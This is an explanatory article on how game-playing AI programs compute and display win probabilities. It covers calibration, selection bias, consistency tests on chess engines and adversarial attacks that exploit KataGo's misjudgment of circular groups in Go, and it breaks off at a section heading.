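# Win-probability displays for game-playing AI: do they help people judge whether its play is sound?

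## What a win-probability display shows and how it is computed

A win-probability display is a number, bar or chart showing the estimated chance that a player will win a game, either from the current position or after a particular move. Programs that play Go, chess and strategy video games compute these estimates to choose their moves, and websites, teaching tools and broadcasters show them beside the game. Spectators use the display to see who is ahead, while developers, students and anyone deciding whether to rely on the program also want to know whether it is playing well and where it goes wrong. That use raises the separate questions of whether the estimate is accurate and whether seeing it helps people judge the play. People may judge the play no better with an accurate estimate, and an attentive reader may still learn something about the play from a wrong one.

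AlphaGo Teach, a tool that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built from its Go program AlphaGo, has a simple win-probability display. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. The tool covers 6,000 popular opening sequences. On each board, it draws coloured circles where human players or AlphaGo would play next, with a number in each circle, such as 46.8. According to DeepMind, the number is AlphaGo's estimate of Black's percentage chance of winning after that move, so Black looks for numbers near 100 and White for numbers near 0.

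A student who plays Black and picks the move marked 46.8 cannot tell from that figure alone whether the move was good. If every other circle shows 44 or less, the student found the best move available in a position slightly worse for Black. If a neighbouring circle shows 52, the student probably missed a better move. Both conclusions also depend on how AlphaGo arrived at 46.8.

### Playouts, evaluation functions and search

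Go and chess involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. To find that result, a program would have to follow every line of play to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the AlphaGo paper, reports roughly 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go. That makes too many lines to follow, so programs estimate the result instead.

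One method is the random playout, or rollout. Starting from the position, the program plays both sides to the end of the game, choosing moves by a quick rule with some randomness, and records who won. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 playouts, the estimate is 62%. That figure estimates Black's chance of winning when both sides use the quick rule, which plays poorly. AlphaGo's playout rule took 2 microseconds to choose a move and matched a human expert's choice 24.2% of the time, while the slower network that AlphaGo used to propose moves took 3 milliseconds and matched 57.0%.

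The other main component is an evaluation function, the learned part of the program that turns a position directly into a score. For AlphaGo this was a neural network, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions from games that an earlier network had played against itself. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's prediction and the actual result, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network thus learns to predict the average result if two copies of the player that generated the games continued from that position. A value v on this scale becomes a win probability of (v + 1) / 2, so 0.2 means 60%. AlphaGo resigns when its best move has a value below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

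Search combines these estimates. The program builds a search tree, the branching set of future moves and positions that it examines before it moves, through many short simulations. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) gives the steps of one simulation:

- Walk down from the current position, at each turn taking a move that has scored well so far or that the search has neglected, until you reach a position not yet in the tree.
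- Evaluate that new position.
- Walk back up to the start and fold the value into the running average of every move on the path.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo valued each new position by averaging the network's estimate equally with the result of a single playout. Suppose the first three simulations through a move return 0.4, 0.6 and −0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Their average is 0.3, which a display would show as 65%. After many more simulations, most of the values in the average come from replies that the search rates as strong, and the percentage stabilizes.

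AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most often, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values are. It searches for longer when the most-visited move and the highest-valued move differ. In AlphaGo Teach, the preferred move "does not always have the highest value" (DeepMind's site, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2017), because each number comes from a separate search of 10 million simulations with some randomness in it. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two moves may therefore be noise.

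A single program can show two win probabilities for the same move. AutoGo, an open-source Go program with a teaching mode, lets the user switch between the network's raw estimate and the estimate after search. Its help text recommends looking for moves where the two differ.

### How a chess score becomes a percentage

Chess engines traditionally report an advantage in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the open-source engine behind much online chess analysis, computed this score at the time as a weighted sum of features chosen by people, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish now uses a neural network. It also passes values up the search tree by minimax, whereas AlphaGo averages them. Minimax assumes that the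 opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player whose move is being evaluated. If a move allows three replies that leave the player at +2, +2 and −3 pawns, a plain average gives +0.33 and minimax gives −3. Programs that average reach the right answer only as their search concentrates on the strong reply. Until then, an easily refuted threat can look promising, and SmartGo's *wishful thinking* attributes some of AlphaGo's bad moves to this.

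A score of +3 means little to most people, so websites convert it. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its formula:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

For an advantage of one pawn (+100), the exponential is exp(−0.368), or 0.692. Dividing 2 by 1 + 0.692 gives 1.182. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 50 gives 9.1, which is added to 50, so the display shows 59.1%. At +300, the exponential is 0.331 and the same steps give 75.1%. An equal position gives exactly 50%.

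The curve flattens towards both ends by design. A player who loses 300 centipawns from an equal position drops from 50% to about 25%, while a player who falls from +900 to +600 drops about 6 points, from 96.5% to 90.1%. Lichess, not Stockfish, labels moves as inaccuracies, mistakes and blunders, based on the size of this drop.

The constant 0.00368208 comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), written by the contributor who fitted it, describes taking Lichess games from June 2022, discarding those with a player rated below 2300 or with less than eight minutes on the clock, and fitting the curve to the remaining 75,000 data points. A rating of 2300 is far above that of an ordinary club player, so when someone rated 1200 sees 75%, that figure is based on the results of much stronger players.

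The label "Win%" can be misleading in chess because games can end in draws. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for several games, scores a draw as 0, halfway between a loss and a win. Converted to a percentage, that midpoint is 50%, which can mean either a dead draw or a sharp position that one side or the other will win. Lichess's 50% for an equal position is ambiguous in the same way, so it is better read as an expected score, with a draw worth half a point, than as a literal chance of winning.

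### Who plays on from here?

Each of these percentages depends on an assumption about the players who will finish the game. A contributor to the Go forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* asked whether the figure, in a game between weak players, is the chance that a weak Black player will win or the chance that AlphaGo would win from that point on. Given how AlphaGo learns and searches, it is the chance that AlphaGo would win.

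In chess the effect is measurable. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, analysed around 4,500 recent tournament games with Stockfish, kept those between closely matched players at grandmaster level, and counted how many points the players scored from each advantage. Grandmasters convert an advantage more often than Lichess's curve predicts. The same type of formula fits their games best with a constant of 0.007545, about twice as large, which turns a one-pawn advantage into 68% where Lichess shows 59%. (At three pawns the refitted curve gives about 91%, but jk_182 found that it overstates the grandmasters' results from there upwards and switched to a different function.)

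Stockfish has a third scale. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, a score of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays an equally strong copy of itself at about a minute per game. Almost all the other games are draws, so the expected score is close to 75%. In a Lichess forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user asks which of the two conversions is valid, and another answers that both are, one for people and the other for engines. That is roughly right, though the Lichess fit predates the new Stockfish scale, and the two conversions define a centipawn slightly differently.

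Stockfish's centipawn scale changes over time. On 1 September 2026 the developers refitted it to about two million recent games, and a position that used to show 78 centipawns now shows about 100, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The change affects only the displayed values, not how the engine plays. A website that adopted this build but kept Lichess's formula would show 59% instead of 57%, and 75% instead of 70%, for the same positions.

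The assumption about who plays the rest of the game matters most when a position is winning but difficult. An engine display might show 95% in a position where only one move keeps the win at each of the next ten turns. The engine finds all ten moves, but a person who finds the right move nine times out of ten gets through the whole sequence about 35% of the time. Lichess acknowledges on its own page that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard the move is to find.

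### Good position, sound move, correct estimate

People looking at a win-probability display tend to merge the questions of whether the position is good, whether the last move was sound, and whether the program has assessed the situation correctly. The percentage is most directly an estimate of how good the position is. It helps people judge the move only when compared with another percentage, and it can't show whether the program's assessment is correct.

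A sound move is one that does not worsen the result the player could get with good play, whatever happens afterwards. So a move can preserve or damage a player's prospects against good play, but never improve them. Lichess says that for an engine "good moves don't exist", because if a strong move is available, the position was already strong. A high or low win probability therefore does not show whether the last move was sound. A defender at 8% who finds the best move has played soundly but is still at 8%, and a player at 99% who carelessly loses a piece may still be at 90%.

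The result of the game is an even worse guide to whether a move was sound. A chess player in a winning endgame can make the one move that preserves the win, then lose the game by blundering ten moves later. The earlier move was still sound. Another player may win after leaving the queen where the opponent could take it for nothing, because the opponent overlooks it, but leaving it there was a mistake.

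A drop in the percentage after a move is evidence, but not proof, that the move was unsound. Under perfect play a chess position is won, drawn or lost, so a move that takes the display from 97% to 90% may have left a won position won and only made the win harder to achieve. The size of an error in the display is also a poor guide to how much it harms the play. If a program overrates every available move by 20 points, it still chooses the move it would have chosen with correct values, because the order of the moves does not change. But when two moves are close, an error of 2 points on one of them can be enough to make the program choose wrongly.

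### Own estimates and outside estimates

The win probability may come from the agent being reviewed or from another program. Its source matters more for judging the agent's play than any detail of the formula.

An agent uses its own estimates to choose its move, so the move it plays will nearly always be at or near the top of its own list. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) built agents for a generalised form of tic-tac-toe. These agents score each square by the predicted chance of winning minus the predicted chance of losing, then pick a square at random, strongly favouring high scores. So in the chart of these scores over time, the chosen square is "always near the top-scorer". If the evaluation function overrates a bad move, the same mistake leads the agent to play the move and the display to show it as the best one.

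Choosing the move with the highest estimate also inflates the displayed win probability. Suppose ten moves each have a true win probability of 50%, and the program's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 58% on average, so the display will typically show a modest advantage when the agent has none. AlphaGo relies on visit counts partly to guard against this error, but no rule for choosing among noisy estimates removes it entirely.

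An agent's own estimate of its chance of winning can still help someone find faults in its play. A sudden drop after the opponent's reply means that the agent had not anticipated that reply. Contradictory estimates can also reveal faults. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues show a StarCraft agent that rated two almost identical purchases at 98.7% and 0.5%. Readers find these faults by comparing estimates, which they cannot do with a single high percentage beside the chosen move.

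An outside estimate, computed by a different and usually stronger program, avoids this circularity. Stockfish has no part in choosing a human player's moves, so a sharp fall in its evaluation after one of them is independent evidence against the move. The same holds when it evaluates a weaker program's moves. But this method requires a stronger program, which is easy to find in chess and may be impossible to find for a new game or a task outside games. Two programs trained in similar ways may also make the same mistakes. The outside estimate also rests on its own assumption about who plays the rest of the game, so it can fall because a move allows a refutation that neither player would ever find. This is appropriate when judging whether the move was sound, but a defect when predicting who will win.

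### Testing the number, and testing its readers

A display's estimates are accurate, or calibrated, if about 70% of the positions it puts at 70% end in wins, and likewise for other percentages. If a calibrated display shows 90% for the player to move in 100 positions from separate games, that player should win about 90 of them. Luck typically shifts that count by about 3 in either direction (the standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1), so 87 wins would be consistent with calibration, but 75 would be strong evidence that the display overestimates the player's chances.

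One game cannot show whether a display is calibrated, because even with a calibrated display, a player at 90% should lose one time in ten. Taking 100 positions from the same game does not help, because they all share one result. DeepMind had this problem when training AlphaGo. When Silver and colleagues trained the evaluation network on successive positions from complete games, it memorised the results, and its squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When they used one position per game, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

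Whether an estimate is calibrated depends on the players and positions it is used for. A contributor to the computer-chess thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* points out that a win probability defined by frequencies depends on which positions are collected and which of their features are considered. jk_182 found that Lichess's curve is too low for grandmasters, though it may be well calibrated for players rated 2300 online. A display can also be calibrated without helping anyone find a bad move. For example, one that always reads 50% is perfectly calibrated for equal opponents in a game without draws.

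A win-probability display should help viewers calibrate their trust, so that they rely on the agent when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Raising or lowering their trust is not an improvement in itself. To measure whether a display helps, an experimenter can show people the same moves with and without it and count how often they accept sound moves and reject flawed ones.

Both counts are necessary, as an invented example makes clear. An agent makes 100 moves, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed:

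| | Sound moves accepted (of 80) | Flawed moves rejected (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With the display | 78 | 4 | 82 |

With the display, recall, the share of flawed moves that people report, falls from 50% to 20%, even though the display is a success by the measure in the last column. Precision, the share of their reports that are real errors, doubles from 33% to 67% because people now report very few moves. The display would hurt a developer looking for faults but might help a user who mostly needs to stop second-guessing a good agent.

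The experimenter also has to know which 20 moves are flawed without relying on the display being tested. They can use a much stronger engine to identify the flawed moves, or plant an error in the agent themselves. They can't use the agent's own estimate, for the same reason that it is poor evidence of whether the agent's play is sound.

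## How the estimate itself goes wrong

Researchers have studied errors in win estimates without human judges, by working out mathematically what happens when an agent acts on imperfect estimates and by testing engines directly. The most common error is the inflation that comes from choosing the highest of several estimates, which can happen even when the program has no fault.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

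Suppose a position has 20 moves, each with a true 60% chance of winning. The agent estimates each move's chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent displays the highest one. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the display shows an average of 60 + 1.87 × 5, or about 69%. The chance that it shows 60% or less is about one in a million, because none of the 20 errors could be positive.

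Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where an organisation ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The gap grows with the number of options. Under the assumptions above, the display would read about 63% with 2 equal moves, 66% with 5 and 73% with 100.

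The result does not depend much on the errors following a bell curve. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show that if m moves are equally good and their errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e, the highest estimate is too high by e × (m − 1) / (m + 1) on average. For 20 moves and the same standard deviation of 5 points, e is 8.7 and the display reads about 68%. They also prove a minimum that holds even when the errors are not independent. If the moves are equally good, the errors sum to zero and the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)), which is 1.1 points in the example.

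A real engine will usually fall between these figures because part of the error is the same for every move and doesn't affect the choice. This happens because one evaluation function produces all 20 estimates and the resulting positions resemble each other. If this shared error makes up three quarters of the error variance, selection adds about 4.7 points instead of 9.3.

The inflation also shrinks when some moves are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, after a reader found that a simulation error had made the effect look too small. With an error of 5 points, their figures translate as follows:

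| True gap between neighbouring moves | Average overstatement of the chosen move | How often the agent picks the best move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.3 points | any choice is equally good |
| 5 points | 2.7 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 1.1 points | 92% |
| 15 points | 0.4 points | 98% |

The display is therefore least accurate when the moves are closest in value. In the 20-move example, every move is worth 60%, so the agent cannot choose badly, but the display is 9 points too high. With a gap of 5 points, the overstatement is smaller, but the agent picks an inferior move about a quarter of the time. Because the overstatement is larger where the agent makes fewer mistakes, a viewer who took it as a sign of bad play would be wrong.

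Trained agents show the same effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN estimates expected scores rather than win probabilities, but it also takes the action with the highest estimate. In the six games the researchers plotted, its predicted scores ended up well above the scores it obtained. In two of those games the overestimates became extreme, and DQN's play deteriorated when they began. DQN is especially prone to overestimating because it learns from its own highest estimates, so an inflated value for one position becomes the training target for the position before it.

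Their remedy was to have one network choose the action and another estimate its value. In the 20-move example, a second program with independent errors would put the chosen move at 60% on average, because the first program is no more likely to choose moves that the second overrates. If the two programs' errors had a correlation of 0.5, that average would be 64.7%. Van Hasselt's second network was only an older copy of the first, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the two stay correlated and some overestimation persists. They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of the agent's experience, which reduced the overestimation further, and the new agent outperformed the earlier one in 47 of 57 Atari games. For the same reason, an outside estimate is preferable to an agent's own.

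Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that needs no second program. In the simplest case, it moves each estimate towards the average for comparable moves. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, an estimate 10 points above average should come down to 5 points above. If all the moves are equally good, it should come down to the average. Applying the correction requires knowing how large the program's errors are, which a bare percentage on a screen doesn't show.

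Search also introduces errors, so a viewer can't correct every display by subtracting a few points. According to *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019), averaging over simulations, as AlphaGo does, underestimates the value of the best available play, while passing the highest value up the search tree overestimates it. If 80 of 100 simulations follow a continuation worth 60% and the other 20 try continuations worth 45%, the average is 57%. Simulations in which the opponent replies weakly raise the average.

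Testing the estimates on a broad sample of positions won't necessarily reveal the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated, but the option it rates highest is worth nothing. The model's large errors occur where it has little data, and they hardly affect its average accuracy, but choosing the highest estimate selects an option with one of these errors. The example is stylised, but the same thing can happen in a game when an agent or its opponent steers play towards positions that were rare in the evaluation function's training data.

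### Conditions a correct estimate must meet

Chosen moves tend to look better than they are, but people can't tell from this tendency which estimates are wrong, and nobody knows the true value of most chess and Go positions. People can still check whether several estimates are consistent with each other.

One condition links each position to the next. The present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that may follow, weighted by their probabilities:

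present value = sum of (probability of each next position × its value)

A displayed win probability should equal the average of its possible values after the next move, weighted by how likely each is. A display of 60% is consistent if the next move is equally likely to bring 80% or 40%. If the two possibilities are 80% and 60%, the display should already have shown 70%. If the estimate assumes best play by both sides, its value after the best move must equal its value before it.

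This condition limits how often a player can lose after reaching a very high win estimate. A player who starts at 50% can reach 99% in at most about half of all games, since otherwise the starting estimate should have been higher. The player should then lose at most 1 in 100 of those games. So the player should reach 99% and still lose in at most about 1 in 200 of all games.

Mirrored positions must also get equal values. Rotating a Go board doesn't change the game. In chess, swapping White's and Black's positions, along with whose turn it is, leaves the player to move with the same prospects.

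Near-identical moves with near-identical consequences should get similar values. This test is looser because someone has to judge whether the consequences are alike, and moving a chess piece just one square further can decide the game. The StarCraft agent fails the test on any reasonable reading, because it gave contradictory ratings to two almost identical purchases.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains how a person can detect a wrong estimate without being able to evaluate the position. If two estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a larger contradiction means a larger minimum error. For example, if a position gets 70% and its mirror image gets 40%, at least one estimate is off by 15 points or more. The check doesn't show which estimate is wrong or whether the agent would have played an unsound move.

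Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A program that averages its evaluation over every rotation and reflection of the board will pass the mirror test automatically, even if the average is badly wrong. The condition on successive positions is more demanding, because an estimate that met it everywhere, including at the end of games with known results, would be correct. But testers can check it at only a few positions. Estimates can stay consistent for dozens of moves and still all depend on the same mistaken assessment of a later position.

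Fluri and colleagues also found that repairing one inconsistency may leave others in place. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, for the probabilities of future world events. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Prompting the model to consider both versions of the question cut this to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording changed the answer by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These were forecasts of news and politics by a model that is now long out of date, but they show why passing one test is weak evidence that an estimate is coherent overall.

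### Consistency tests on chess engines

Fluri and colleagues ran their main tests on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that searches the way AlphaZero does. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games and gave the engine 400 search steps for each, enough for it to play better than any human. They compared the engine's estimate for each position with its estimate for the colour-swapped mirror image. They also compared the estimates before and after the engine's recommended move, and before and after forced moves, where the player has only one legal option. A forced move cannot change the result a player is heading for, so the estimate should stay the same.

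Testing rotations and reflections required 200,000 artificial positions, because pawns move in only one direction and rotating a board with pawns changes the position. Each artificial position gave both sides the same four non-pawn pieces, and the test recorded the largest gap in the estimate among seven transformed versions.

The gaps below are in percentage points of expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

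| Check on Leela | Gap over 2.5 points | Gap over 12.5 points | Gap over 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small contradictions are therefore common on some checks, and large ones are rare on all of them. In one large contradiction, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning a position from a master game and recommended moving a rook to e8. The move was a blunder because it gave White a chance to force checkmate, but the display didn't show this until after the move, when Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

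More search reduced these failures, but slowly. With a single search step, which amounts to using the evaluation function alone, 3.2% of recommended moves changed the estimate by more than 25 points. This fell to 0.03% at 400 steps and below 0.01% at 3,200. That eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 steps cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

A deliberate search found serious failures more often than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered artificial positions and kept those with the largest contradictions. At 1,600 search steps, gaps over 25 points appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of randomly generated ones. A failure rate measured on random positions therefore underestimates how often an opponent who can choose where to look would find failures.

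Stockfish 15.1, set to about the same playing strength as Leela, showed more large contradictions. Swapping the colours changed its estimate by more than 25 points in 0.9% of positions. This is partly because of how Stockfish converts its scores to win probabilities. It reports a 100% win once its confidence is high enough, whereas Leela gives the extreme values only for a forced checkmate. Fluri and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two engines directly, and take the result as a sign that Stockfish's conversion was poorly calibrated at the time.

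Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish with its older, hand-written evaluation function. With 4.1 million search steps, enough to match the strength of the neural-network version at 81,000, the older version gave contradictory evaluations less often. When both had 81,000 steps, the older version was about as inconsistent on most checks and far more inconsistent on rotated boards. Deeper search seems to have improved consistency more than a better evaluation function did, although Fluri and colleagues call this only slight evidence.

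### Circular groups in Go

The best-documented case of a program displaying near-certainty in a position it is losing comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first circulated in 2022). Many amateurs and professionals analyse their games with KataGo, using its win estimates as an outside assessment of their play.

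Wang and colleagues built an opponent that beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was searching with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. Their opponent is otherwise a poor player, ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, on a public Go server.

The opponent beats KataGo by exploiting a mistake it makes about one shape, a ring of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent sets up a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the opponent then surrounds the ring. A human player can see that the ring is in danger and either connect it to safety or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until the opponent captures it. The ring is usually large enough that losing it decides the game.

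In games KataGo went on to lose, its estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games, the estimate swung wildly between winning and losing before it settled. The opponent's estimate for the same games was less confident and changed much more gradually.

The win probability collapses too late to be a useful warning. A Go expert on the team reviewed 25 lost games from each of two sets and found the last point at which KataGo could still have won. On average, that point came 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before with 10 million. The decisive mistake had usually already happened by the time the display fell, so someone who blamed the last move before the drop would usually be wrong.

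KataGo, like AlphaGo, learns its estimates from games against itself, so 99% might be correct for a game between two copies of KataGo. Two copies with the same blind spot might both ignore the ring, and the player shown at 99% might go on to win. The number would still be wrong as a guide to whether KataGo's moves are sound, because a sound move has to hold up against good play.

#### Where search helps and where it does not

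More search made the error less frequent but did not remove it. The opponent still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. At 10 million, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Wang and colleagues also tested single positions. They picked ten in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made the mistake that lost it the game. With 500,000 visits, its first choice was a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and let it search each position for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

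If most of the lines examined end before the capture, the evaluation function still rates the ring as safe at the end of nearly every line, and a move that rescues it looks like a wasted turn. Averaging a million such evaluations gives a stable number with the same error.

KataGo has a second weakness, in which the refutation is only one move away. A Go game ends when both players pass. Another opponent built by Wang and colleagues lured KataGo, playing without search, into passing when the scoring rules in force gave the opponent the win. In 250 games, KataGo's estimate after its final move was always above 99.5%, yet it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. With 32 visits of search, KataGo no longer fell for the trick. The estimates for the two weaknesses looked equally certain on the display, although even a billion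 visits did not correct the first.

#### Would another program have noticed?

An outside estimate helps only if the other program assesses the ring correctly. Without further adjustment, the opponent built to beat KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that learned from self-play. Those rates are low, but the programs were playing at a level that even the best human players almost never beat. The Go expert on the team then learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, each set to 100,000 search visits per move. Other people later did the same against several more programs.

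Adding a second self-trained program to the display might therefore add a second wrong number. An estimator trained on the relevant positions can be much more accurate. In the passing games, the opponent's evaluation function predicted that the opponent would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Neural networks evidently can assess such positions correctly, but KataGo's had not learned to.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

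In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with circular groups. The original opponent soon stopped beating the retrained networks, winning none of 50 games against one of them at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues adapted the opponent, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The added training had worked on the examples it included but had not taught KataGo to recognise circular groups in general.

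Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether a more thorough defence would work. They first tested KataGo networks that had been through more than twice as much of this training. A new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times the 64 visits they treat as enough for superhuman play. The new attacker also used a ring, but a larger and more oblong one than before.

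Their second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers almost every time, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against that defender at 65,536 visits. A separately developed attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 visits. These attackers all relied on circular groups but varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

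The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might explain why it misreads a ring that stretches across a large area. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Circular attacks beat that program too. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgment of such a group.

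These results are win rates rather than displayed percentages, so they are indirect evidence about the estimate. But a program that valued the ring correctly would rescue it while it still could, so the attackers' win rates suggest that the evaluation error, a wrong win probability for a position, remained under all three defences.

One attacker in the same study used no ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then exploited a rule against repeating earlier board positions. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective with more search. Someone who had learned to distrust KataGo's estimate whenever a ring appeared would have missed this weakness.

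### How rare these failures are

Strong programs rarely make gross errors in their estimates in ordinary play. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with circular groups before their own work, despite years of heavy public use. The position tends not to arise unless someone sets out to create it. The opponent Wang and colleagues used could build it only on boards of at least 12 × 12 points, but that limit doesn't protect KataGo in normal games, which use a 19 × 19 board.

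In the chess test, Leela's estimate at 400 search steps changed by more than 25 points after the move it recommended in 0.03% of positions. If a master-level game contains 40 middlegame positions like those in the test, roughly one game in 80 would contain such a jump. At 3,200 steps, it would be fewer than one in 250. At 400 steps, an analyst who reviews one game a week might see a jump every year or two, while a website that analyses thousands of games a day would produce many each day.

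Selection can inflate the estimate in any position with several comparable moves, typically by a few percentage points, but it seldom misleads anyone about who is ahead. A calibration test on a few thousand ordinary games could detect this inflation but could easily miss the circular-group failure, because the sample might not contain any circular groups.

The rare failures hardly matter to a student reviewing games against other students, but they matter a great deal when an opponent is looking for positions that cause them. Even without a program's help, a strong player can sometimes reach a position that the evaluation function misjudges, as Lee Sedol did in his fourth game against AlphaGo in 2016.

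## What players and developers noticed when they thought aloud

Engine tests show how a win estimate fails, but not whether a person looking at it would notice. In a series of small studies from 2020 on, researchers at Oregon State University showed people an agent's own estimates and recorded how people interpreted them. In some studies, participants thought aloud, saying what was on their minds as they worked. In others, they wrote short answers or discussed the agent as a team.

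Small studies of this kind can show how people use a display, including misreadings its designers did not foresee, but not how much the display helps. If 3 of 11 people misread a chart, the share among similar people could be anywhere between about 6% and 61%. Without a comparison group without the chart, nobody knows how well the same people would have judged the agent unaided.

### The Tug of War game and its agent

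Most of the studies use Tug of War, a game the Oregon State researchers built with the engine of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy video game. Two computer players compete on a map with two lanes, and each has a base at its own end of each lane. The game lasts up to 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Before each round, each player decides what to buy without seeing the other's choice, and may buy in only one lane.

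The players spend most of their money on buildings, each of which sends out one soldier per round for the rest of the game. Marines cost 50 and beat immortals, immortals cost 200 and beat banelings, and banelings cost 75 and beat marines. The soldiers march and fight on their own. A player can also buy up to three pylons, which raise its income. The first player to destroy one of the opponent's bases wins. If all four bases survive the 40th round, the player with the weakest base loses.

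A player may have tens of thousands of possible purchases in a round, too many to examine one by one. The agent copes with this by means of three learned functions, which Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe in most detail:

- The action ranker gives each possible purchase a quick score, so that the agent can drop all but the most promising.
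- The transition function predicts the next position, including the number of soldiers of each type in each part of each lane and the health of every base.
- The evaluation function gives the agent's chance of winning from a predicted position.

The agent combines these functions in a search tree that looks two rounds ahead. It keeps 20 of its own purchases and 10 of the opponent's, and predicts the next position for each of the 200 combinations. From each of those positions, it keeps 5 of its own purchases and 3 of the opponent's, giving 3,000 final positions. The evaluation function rates these positions, and minimax carries the ratings back to the 20 initial purchases. The percentage beside a purchase is therefore the rating of a predicted position one minute later, assuming the opponent does whatever hurts the agent most.

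The agent learned by playing against earlier versions of itself for two days, after which Lam and colleagues thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game. A chess program can use the rules to compute exactly which position follows a move, but this agent has to predict it. It can therefore make transition errors, which are wrong predictions of the next position, as well as evaluation errors. A transition error can make the win percentage wrong even when the evaluation function is accurate, because the function then rates a position that will never occur. The action ranker and the evaluation function also come from the same learned function, so a good purchase that it underrates may never enter the tree.

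### Eleven students with a tree on paper

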